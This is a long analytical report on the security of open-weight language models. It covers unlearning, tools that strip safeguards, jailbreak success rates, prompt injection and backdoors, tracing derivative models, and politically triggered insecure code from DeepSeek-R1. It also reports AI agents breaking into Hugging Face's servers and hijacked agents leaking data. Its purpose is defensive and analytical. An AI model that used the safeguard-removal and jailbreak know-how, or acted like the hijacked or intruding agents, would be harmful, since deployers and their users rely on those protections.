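The surest way to remove a text from a model is to train a new model without it. This is very expensive for a large model, and the new model may still learn parts of the text from quotations on other websites. Developers have therefore looked for ways to make an existing model forget a text, which they call unlearning. They usually train the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the text, while changing its other answers as little as possible.

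In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. After about one hour of computing on a graphics card, the model appeared unfamiliar with the books and did nearly as well as before on general tests. In 2024 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the model with a wider set of questions. They could still reliably get more knowledge of the books from it than they would expect from a model that had never learned about them. Both teams focused mainly on the story and characters, which are harder to remove than exact wording because so many other texts discuss them.

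A simple test can also miss exact wording that survives unlearning. If unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.99 to 0.85, the probability of the whole passage falls from 61% to 0.03%. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so a tester might report that the passage is gone. But at 0.85 the right token is still the most likely one at every step, so anyone running the weights can set the software to always take the most likely token and get the whole passage on the first try. Cooper and colleagues mention newer work in which this or a similar method often extracted passages close to the threshold in a single attempt. A developer should also test with longer openings, since going from 50 to 800 tokens made such a difference for *Beloved*.

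Quantization can bring back text that unlearning had suppressed. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported tests of unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. Many of unlearning's changes to the weights were small enough to disappear in rounding, as with the correction to Nemotron.

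Even with a perfect method for removing *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could only publish a new version for future downloads, and existing copies would still contain the book. If the new version also removed personal data, anyone with both versions could compare the probabilities they give to a list of names and addresses. The entries whose probabilities fall sharply are likely to be the ones the developer wanted to hide. A person who asks for removal after the weights are public could therefore draw attention to the details they want removed.

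Developers can do much more before publication, while they still have the only copy of the weights. They can remove duplicates and personal details from the training data and test the model for memorized text.

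## Llama and Gemma without safeguards: which flaws still matter when an attacker holds the weights

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. It was testing altered open-weight models with Alice, an AI safety company. According to the report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the altered Llama answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack on a crowd, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

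Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. An attacker who does this, or downloads a copy that someone else has altered, gains little from a new jailbreak. The same jailbreak can still do harm in a company's chatbot, because its users cannot change the weights.

### How many altered models there are

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

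Hugging Face's listings show the same growth. An NPR report from 2026, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 models there that people had altered with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. By October 2026, a search for that method's name returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, counted more broadly and found over 29,000 repositories in late September that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because one altered model can account for several repositories, for instance if volunteers upload quantized copies of it.

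Developers have not been able to prevent this by training models to refuse more firmly. In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), Alice's technology chief describes a test of six models. The company altered each model with Weidmann's tool and sent it 110 dangerous requests, on subjects from biological weapons to phishing. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron refused every request before it was altered and answered every one afterward. In August, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that its researchers and the nonprofit FAR.AI had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of all of them.

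A model that complies with a harmful request may not give competent help. Tech Against Terrorism scores models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refuse terrorist requests, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 after alteration. The score reflects whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the organization's earlier pilot, says that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models.

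Nobody knows how people use most of these copies, because they run on private computers. Some users have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, advanced closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate removing refusals with harm. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models it tested. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, though this is weak evidence.

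### Running the model or facing someone else's product

An attacker who runs the model chooses the weights, writes the instructions and can leave out any filter. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured how well GLM-5.2's safeguards withstood prompts. It warns that however well those safeguards performed, people who host the model themselves can get around them. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

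An attacker who targets a model someone else has deployed has much less control. They can send messages to the product or place text where the model will read it, but the deployer decides what else the model can see and do. In this case the model's refusals do protect someone, although the deployer may have added other defenses.

Open weights also help this second attacker. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks prepared on a downloaded base model often work on private fine-tunes of it, and no host sees the attempts that fail on the downloaded copy. But the download doesn't include a deployer's instructions and filters, so the attacker cannot test jailbreaks against the whole product beforehand.

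An attacker who has the weights of a very large model may still be unable to run it. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that an individual with hardware at home cannot run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such a person can use Kimi K3 only through someone else's service, and needs a jailbreak if that service refuses. *Guardrails Under Test* calls size a logistics barrier because this protection ends if somebody with enough computers removes the safeguards and offers the altered model online. Until then, a jailbreak of a very large open-weight model helps an ordinary attacker more than a jailbreak of a model that fits on a laptop.

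### Six kinds of flaw

Most flaws do not make a model answer forbidden questions, so they still matter after an attacker removes the refusals. The table below includes adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered texts or pictures that make a model err, like those that misled the text classifiers and the systems built on CLIP. It also includes insecure generated code, meaning programs written by a model that contain security holes, usually unintended ones.

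| Flaw | Use to someone running their own copy | Who is harmed | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Little, since they can remove the refusals | The deployer and its users, and the victims of any misuse | Yes for deployers, who can add filters; hardly at all against people with altered copies |
| Prompt injection | Practice for attacks on others | The user whose data or tools the model can reach | Yes; deployers can limit the tools and require confirmation |
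| Backdoor | None, unless they know the trigger and who else has the model | The deployer and its customers | Yes, if the trigger is specific enough to test for and block |
| Memorized data | High, since they can search the weights directly | Authors and people whose details are in the weights | Partly; deployers can filter, but a detailed report can expose the data further |
| Adversarial input | Practice for attacks on others | Whoever relies on the model's judgment | Yes, if the deployer can add a second check |
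| Insecure generated code | A way to learn which mistakes the model repeats | Whoever runs the program, and its users | Yes; programmers can find and correct the code |

The victim of prompt injection is the person running the model. CAISI warns that a hijacked AI agent, a model that acts through other software, may send out the user's sensitive data or download and run malicious code. Removing the model's refusals does not protect the user from this or from a backdoor, and someone who downloads an altered model from a stranger has to trust that stranger as well as the original developer.

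Unlike most flaws, memorized data matters more when an attacker holds the weights, because it is easier to extract from the weights than through a product. The person harmed may never have used the model. A warning that a model has memorized someone's address lets deployers filter it from their products, but people who want the address may learn from the warning where to look.

A security hole in generated code is easier to repair than the other flaws because the code can be patched like any other software. Suppose a researcher finds that a popular open-weight model usually makes the same mistake when it writes login pages. Nobody can correct every copy of the model, but each company that used it can search its own programs for the mistake and fix them through normal updates. New programs will keep having the mistake until the company changes models or checks for it automatically.

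The table lists each flaw with its usual victim, but a real case can combine several flaws. For example, a jailbreak hidden in an email reaches the model as a prompt injection. The harm depends on what the model can do for the person reading the email, so a tester's report should describe the deployment as well as the prompt.

### Cisco's tests of eight models

Deployers who rely on a model's refusals need to know whether the refusals last through a conversation. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight models in November 2025. The team works for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and used the company's own testing software.

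In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. An attack counted as successful if the model produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private or otherwise broke its restrictions. In the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker. In each conversation, it pursued one of 96 harmful aims with one of five strategies, usually over five to ten exchanges, and adapted each message to the previous answer. It also judged whether the attack had reached its aim.

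The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35 | 39.66 |
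| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33 | 25.86 |

On average, 13.11% of the single prompts and 64.21% of the longer attacks succeeded. The paper describes this as an increase of 2 to 10 times, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. The two tests also used different requests, and the attacker in the second could adapt, so the increase isn't due only to longer conversations. Still, a deployer who tests a chatbot only with single prompts can badly underestimate how often a patient attacker will succeed.

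Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between developers' models to the developers' priorities. Meta tells deployers to tailor safety to their own use, and Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI emphasize safety more in their model documentation, and their models did better in long conversations. The explanation is plausible for Mistral and Meta, whose statements leave protection to the deployer.

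This explanation is less convincing for Google. The Gemma model had only 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama, and a model that small may fail to follow a complex conversation or to give a useful harmful answer. Gemma also did worse than four of the other models on single prompts, which would be surprising if its safety training were unusually strong. Chang and colleagues recommend comparing models of several sizes from the same developer, which would help separate these causes.

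The exact percentages also deserve caution because the samples were small. The paper reports 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 for each if divided equally, so a difference of a few points could be chance. It also warns that the automatic judge may have made errors in both directions. The choice of judge can change a result greatly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they checked for certain keywords, but only 2.7% of the time when another language model judged it by stricter instructions.

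Nguyen and colleagues also show that an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. They generated 100 responses to each unchanged request and counted the request as successful if at least one response was successful. Under the stricter judge, half of the requests succeeded. An attacker can repeat a prompt just as easily against a deployed model, unless the deployer limits attempts, so Cisco's single-turn rates probably understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

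### Are the models of 2026 harder to jailbreak?

The newer results vary widely. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official API and reported the results in May in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plainly harmful request, but with three kinds of jailbreak they got harmful answers 98% to 100% of the time on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

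One of the three attacks was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. Struppek and colleagues estimate that using it would take an attacker about 15 minutes. It required only a user message, so any visitor to a product built on the model could try it. The other two also required access to the system prompt, and one of them to the beginning of the model's answer. A typical public chatbot gives its visitors neither, so these two attacks matter mainly to companies that offer the model through an API.

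Struppek and colleagues use the old jailbreak to illustrate that nobody can patch released weights, but they tested it on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could have blocked the known text or added a filter there, just as the developer of a closed model could. The inability to patch released weights explains why the flaw remains in downloaded copies, but not why the official API was still vulnerable.

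CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 is more encouraging for deployers. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and placed 31 publicly known prompt injections in emails, calendar entries and documents. None made the model carry out the attacker's task. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones.

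GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on browser software without an openly malicious purpose. Someone who wants that kind of help can get it without a jailbreak or an altered copy if they don't reveal a bad intention, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not stop them.

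Testers rate GLM-5.2 differently. F5 Labs' *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* gives it a July 2026 score of 46.58 for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81.13, and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 93.08. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The two evaluations used different attacks and compared different sets of models, so both findings may be correct, but a deployer can't safely choose a model from one published score. CAISI also cautions that Z.ai's own API might give different results from the copy CAISI ran.

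Closed models can be just as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) applied Cisco's approach to 15 closed models and found multi-turn success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate by almost 45 percentage points. The models were tested without the filters of a finished product, so these figures are weak evidence of how well customers are protected.

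In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models through their public APIs, with any defenses the providers had in place. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as working on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 candidates, but they left out stronger, more expensive methods that search against the live model.

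Timm and colleagues attribute strong results to several layers of protection, such as separate input and output filters. A provider that hosts an open-weight model can add these too. Customers of a well-defended host may therefore be better protected than users of a poorly defended closed product, but each host has to build and maintain its own defenses.

### Is a jailbreak of an open-weight model worth reporting?

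Someone could argue that reporting a flaw in released weights takes the researcher's time and the developer's attention without making anyone safer. The developer cannot fix the copies that others hold, and anyone who wants forbidden answers can download an altered model that gives them more reliably than a jailbreak does.

The argument is largely right about the removal of safeguards itself. Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub, which hosts the tool, before sharing its findings with the Financial Times. Google would have learned little from a private warning, because it described the removal as "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The argument also holds for a jailbreak that only gets a small model to repeat dangerous information from its weights, because an attacker can get the same information from an altered copy in about the same time.

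Jailbreaks still matter when a product contains something that the weights do not. Suppose a bank builds its customer assistant on Llama and lets it look up accounts. An altered copy of Llama on an attacker's laptop has no access to the bank's data or tools, so the attacker has to go through the bank's copy to reach them. If a jailbreak makes the bank's assistant ignore its instructions, the attacker may be able to reach other people's records or send messages in the bank's name.

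The bank should have given the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's account instead of relying on refusals. A jailbreak would then reveal much less. But products do not always follow this rule, and a report that the model's refusals fail in long conversations gives a deployer a concrete reason to check whether theirs does. Some risks remain even when the model has access to nothing. A school that offers pupils a tutor built on an open-weight model is responsible for what the tutor tells them, even though a determined pupil could have installed an altered model at home.

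A vulnerability report can also improve the next release. The jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 was public before FAR.AI tried it on V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could have tested V4-Pro against it and trained the model to resist it before publishing the weights. But developers don't always respond to reports. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in September 2026 and told the developer, but had received no answer when CBS News wrote about it the following month. The attack interfered with the model's system instructions, which anyone running their own copy already controls. It could threaten other companies' products if their users can influence those instructions, so those companies would need to know about it too.

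FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable flaws with the wider community. A jailbreak of an open-weight model belongs in both groups, because the developer and other hosts can block it on their own servers but downloaded copies stay vulnerable. A short embargo would give hosts time to prepare filters, as it would with backdoor triggers.

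Researchers still have to choose what to report, because jailbreaks are easy to produce in large numbers. Timm and colleagues found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone by having an expert combine known techniques. A deployer who blocked them one by one would never finish. A report is more useful if it identifies the technique that many successful prompts share, the access an attacker needs and the products on which the attack worked.

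## Hugging Face's model tree: finding the models that may inherit a flaw

When someone reports a flaw in an open-weight model, the people running its fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies need to learn that their models may have it too. Hugging Face publishes lineage metadata, which records the model each model was built from. Uploaders supply this metadata, and many leave it blank. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the hub's 1.5 million models had a parent listed. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent.

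### The base-model field

The text on a model's page comes from a file called the model card. The file begins with metadata, short labeled entries that software can read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can enter the parent model's name in a field called "base_model", or list several parents for a merge. Unless the uploader states how the new model was derived, the hub infers whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy.

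Hugging Face shows a model's listed parent on the model's page and lets users search for every model listed under a given parent. Repeating the search for each child produces a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, whose tree had 147 models in five generations. Granite's 18 children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own.

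Many programs for training models fill in metadata automatically at upload. Otherwise the uploader decides whether to add it, and Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that a card is not required. Other people can suggest a missing entry. For example, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed one in *Add base model metadata* so that a model's tree would appear on its page, and the request was accepted.

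### Following a notice down the tree

In the earlier example, a law firm fine-tuned version 1.0 of a model, a hobbyist merged the result with a German fine-tune, and a volunteer quantized the merge for a company's customer service. The developer can post a notice about a flaw on version 1.0's page and fill in a field that makes the page link to version 1.1. But the company never visits that page, because it downloaded the model from the volunteer's page.

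To warn the company, someone has to search for models whose listed parent is version 1.0, which finds the two fine-tunes. A search for children of the fine-tunes finds the merge, and another finds the quantized copy. If an uploader left a model's parent field empty, the search misses that model and may miss everything built from it.

The search misses a larger share of each generation because it can reach a model only if every page in the chain names its parent. Suppose, for illustration, that uploaders name the parent on 60% of pages, independently of one another. In a family without merges, the search would then find 60% of the children, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the grandchildren and 0.6³, or about 22%, of the great-grandchildren.

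A merge is easier to find because it can be reached through either parent. There is a 60% chance that the hobbyist names the parents, and a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance that at least one parent is listed as derived from version 1.0. The company therefore has about a 50% chance of finding the merge and a 30% chance of finding the quantized copy, which are still too low to rely on.

An entry can also be wrong. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had to allow for loops in the records, such as two adapters each listed as the other's parent. Other entries were once correct but now point to a page that no longer exists. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 parent models, of which 1,612 had been deleted. The deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone broke 3,038 references, and the researchers restored its place in the tree by hand.

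If someone uploads an unchanged copy of a model and leaves the base-model field empty, the copy looks like a new base model, and its fine-tunes end up in a separate tree. Comparing hashes would reconnect only the exact copies.

The tree also leaves out private fine-tunes and most finished products. A company that sells access to a model through an API may never name the base model. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source licenses, states that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. This is one person's remark, but the model tree cannot show such a case unless the company fills in a public page.

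Public code can also show where a model is used, because a program usually has to name a model to download it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of them by name in 5,040 projects, though some of the uses were only tests. License terms are a much worse guide than names, since *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of code projects kept the terms of models with use-based restrictions.

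### Three large measurements

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covered 1.86 million models and found chains of nearly 40 generations. About 67% of the models had a model card, whereas Horwitz and colleagues reported that more than half had none. The two studies come from the same year and do not explain the difference, so neither figure is precise. *Anatomy* also found that models in family trees almost always had a card, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. The license changed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 pairs, and a warning in the parent's card could similarly be missing from the child's.

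Long chains are more common among language models than among vision models. Horwitz and colleagues examined over 314,000 models and found that more than 96% of the vision models were one step from the original release, compared with 55% of the language models. Over 5% of the language models were at least five steps away. At the hypothetical rate of 60% per step, a search would find about 8% of the models five steps down.

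*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with two or more rounds of derivation account for only 7% of downloads, so tracing just the children of a flawed model would help many deployers. A notice only on the original model's page would not be enough. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

Xu and colleagues studied whether information passes down the tree when the parent is known. They extracted 1,033,781 parent-child links from 2,142,823 repositories in October 2025, using the text of the cards as well as the metadata. They checked the method on 417 repositories, with another AI model as judge. About 94% of the extracted links were correct, and the method found about 94% of the links that existed.

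Xu and colleagues started with 1,916 original models whose licenses restrict harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, and followed 133,812 descendants. The share that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so each step kept about 59% of it. The similarity to the invented 60% is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. The researchers already knew these models' parents, but the restrictions disappeared because uploaders did not repeat them.

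Security warnings would probably disappear in a similar way if each uploader had to copy them onto the next page. Hugging Face could avoid this by automatically showing a warning on the page of every recorded descendant. The warning would miss only models with missing or wrong links.

Xu and colleagues also measured what share of descendants had enough public information to determine whether a restriction applied. The share was 38% after one step and 9% after seven, though it sometimes exceeded half between the second and fourth steps. Each depth contains different models, so these figures do not show information being steadily lost along a single chain. The researchers call the depth at which the share falls below 20%, here seven steps, the "governance horizon".

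They then simulated ways to fill the gaps. Copying a license down from an ancestor did not move the horizon until more than half of the incomplete pages were corrected, because many families had no ancestor with a clear license. Requiring every uploader to declare a license moved it to about 20 steps when 75% of those pages were corrected. The same reasoning favors a compulsory parent field at upload, with "none" as a permitted answer, because software can copy a known ancestor from page to page but cannot supply one that nobody entered.

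Ordinary software packages have better records of their dependencies because a program fails if it cannot find a component it needs. A fine-tune is a complete model and runs without its parent, so nobody has to record the link. Adapters are an exception, since their users have to load the base model too.

### What happened to real warnings

Nguyen and colleagues traced models with faults such as files that can run hidden code when loaded. Of the 16,977 models that the scanner flagged, 136 had recorded children, 419 in all. The scanner had also flagged 43 of these children.

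The other 376 were not necessarily clean. One widely used model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had 24 recorded fine-tunes. Only four of these had switched to a safer file format, and most had not been scanned. The warning stayed on the original model's page while people kept using its derivatives.

These faults are easier to fix than a jailbreak because an uploader can save the same weights in a safer format. If warnings about them still fail to reach derivative models, warnings about flaws that require retraining are unlikely to do better.

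### Inferring the parent from the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tune usually remains closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between two models by adding up the squared differences between their weights. Suppose three weights are 0.80, 0.10 and −0.30 in one model and 0.82, 0.09 and −0.30 in another. The distance is 0.02² + 0.01² + 0² = 0.0005. An unrelated model with weights of −0.40, 0.55 and 0.20 has a distance of about 1.9 from the first.

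The researchers use upload dates to tell which of two models is the parent, because the distance between them does not show which came first. In the documented pairs, the parent was older 99.73% of the time. They also assume that quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. Other rules handle duplicates, chains of models saved during a single training run, and groups of models trained from one parent with different settings. In these groups, the model closest to another is often its sibling rather than its parent.

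They tested the method on three families. The table shows the percentage of models for which each method found the right parent.

| Family | Always guessing the most common parent | Earlier method based on weights | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15 | 33 | 79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 19 | 80 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37 | 51 | 85 |

The new method therefore gets the parent wrong for 15% to 21% of models. A wrong parent in the right family still leads back to the original base, so the error matters less if the flaw began there. But if someone planted a backdoor in one fine-tune, the search could flag the wrong branch. The test also began with models already sorted into families and used the parents named on the model cards of merges where available, so it does not show how well the method would work on a hub with no records.

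Tracing descent by comparing weights can go wrong when a model has been reposted. The main repost of Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2024, so its upload date makes it look newer than fine-tunes made in 2022. A model's owner can also hide its descent by rearranging its internal units. The PGP-Guard defense does this, so a company that used it would make its model harder to trace. The method also doesn't work on models available only through an API, because there are no weights to compare.

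### Testing the answers

Testers can check whether a hosted model derives from another by comparing the two models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same inputs and test whether their outputs agree more than those of unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than many models in commercial use.

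Searching a whole market would give more false alarms. Suppose a test finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. If 20 of 1,000 products were built on the flawed model, the test would correctly flag 17 products and wrongly flag 49. A flag is therefore a reason to ask a company about its model, but it doesn't prove that the product was built on the flawed one.

A host who wants to hide the base can interfere with the test. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspect model's text answers, assumes that the host does not detect, filter or alter the responses to its questions. That assumption is risky in a license dispute, where the host may have something to hide, but more reasonable for a security notice, since most deployers would want to know that their product has a flaw.

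*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another by using the order of the original model's training examples. Later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones, so a derivative should still show a pattern that matches that order. Developers usually shuffle the examples at random, so a chance match is unlikely. The test doesn't require the developer to change the model before release, but it does require a record of the order.

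### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also plant a fingerprint, a harmless backdoor that makes the model and its derivatives give a fixed reply to a secret input. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often forgot earlier kinds of fingerprint after extensive fine-tuning. Its own method combines a secret text with a simple instruction, and the paper reports that this kind of fingerprint survives large-scale fine-tuning.

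To check a hosted product for a fingerprint, the tester has to send the secret input, and a host who recognizes it can block it from then on. Someone with the weights may be able to train the model to stop giving the expected reply. A fingerprint also has to be added before release, so it cannot help trace models already released without one.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text or pictures a model produces. In principle it lets people recognize the model's output without querying the model, but it is easier to lose. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, editing the weights or changing how the model runs can remove labels built into open weights. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning could also remove a base model's fingerprints from its images. A missing watermark or fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that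 a model comes from somewhere else.

### Bills of materials and signed models

All these methods rely on an outsider to look for derivatives, but deployers can check their own products using a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Software companies already use these lists to find out whether they have a faulty component. For the customer service company, the list would include the quantized copy, the merge, both fine-tunes and version 1.0. When an advisory names version 1.0, the company's software can find it in the list, even though the product is private and doesn't appear in any public tree.

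Two standard formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, have versions for AI. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), both can describe the full chain of models and data, but nothing fills them in automatically. The paper recommends tools that would generate the lists from existing metadata, which would save work but leave the same gaps. The largest gap would be training data, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their datasets. Two models trained on the same documents can share memorized text or a backdoor planted through the data even if neither descends from the other, and without dataset information that connection is hard to find.

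A digital signature shows who released a file and whether it has changed. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A user of a reposted model could then confirm that it is the original publisher's file. The signature does not show that the model is safe, since a developer can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

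To record a model's descent, the maker of each derivative has to sign a statement that identifies its parent and gives the hashes of both files. If an advisory includes the hash of the flawed release, software can follow these statements from a quantized copy back to that release, even though the copy has a different hash. A maker can still lie or leave out a parent, but the signature on a false statement would identify who made it.

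Xu and colleagues recommend signed records of this kind, along with hub-run registries of derivatives, but describe the technology as immature. Deployers would also have to check the records. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 program files that use flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found showed the programs verifying where a model came from. Signatures would therefore help most if the common loading tools checked them by default.

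### Testing the models on the list

Even a complete family tree would show only which models might have a flaw, because fine-tuning removes some jailbreaks and backdoors and leaves others. Each deployer therefore has to test the copy it runs. A developer with limited time can test the most downloaded descendants first and publish the test so that the owners of private models can run it.

A model built from a fine-tune that passes may still have the flaw. A simple merge keeps only half of each parent's changes, so a flaw that two fine-tunes lost through different changes could return when someone merges them. The merge therefore needs its own test even if both parents passed.

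## Warnings about DeepSeek-R1: what disclosure achieves when no fix is possible

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Two American organizations issued warnings about it later that year. In September, CAISI announced that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than agents built on leading US models. In November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek could not correct the copies that others held, so the value of the warnings depended on what the people running those copies could do and on whether DeepSeek's later models were better.

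### Code for a company in Tibet

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 itself, so that filters on DeepSeek's app or API would not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model to generate code, and the researchers added phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, so every model in the test received 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

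Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers to check the scoring model, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, but these figures give 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

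The difference is also less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike ran 250 prompts for each combination of phrases, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 35 comparisons. With about 120 comparisons, three or four such gaps would be likely even if the model were unbiased. CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences but doesn't describe a correction for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code less secure.

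R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases it often planned the program in detail and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without any filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the management page. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the site had severe security holes. When they asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were milder.

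CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Its tests do not establish the cause, but the company suggests that training on political content may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code R1 wrote.

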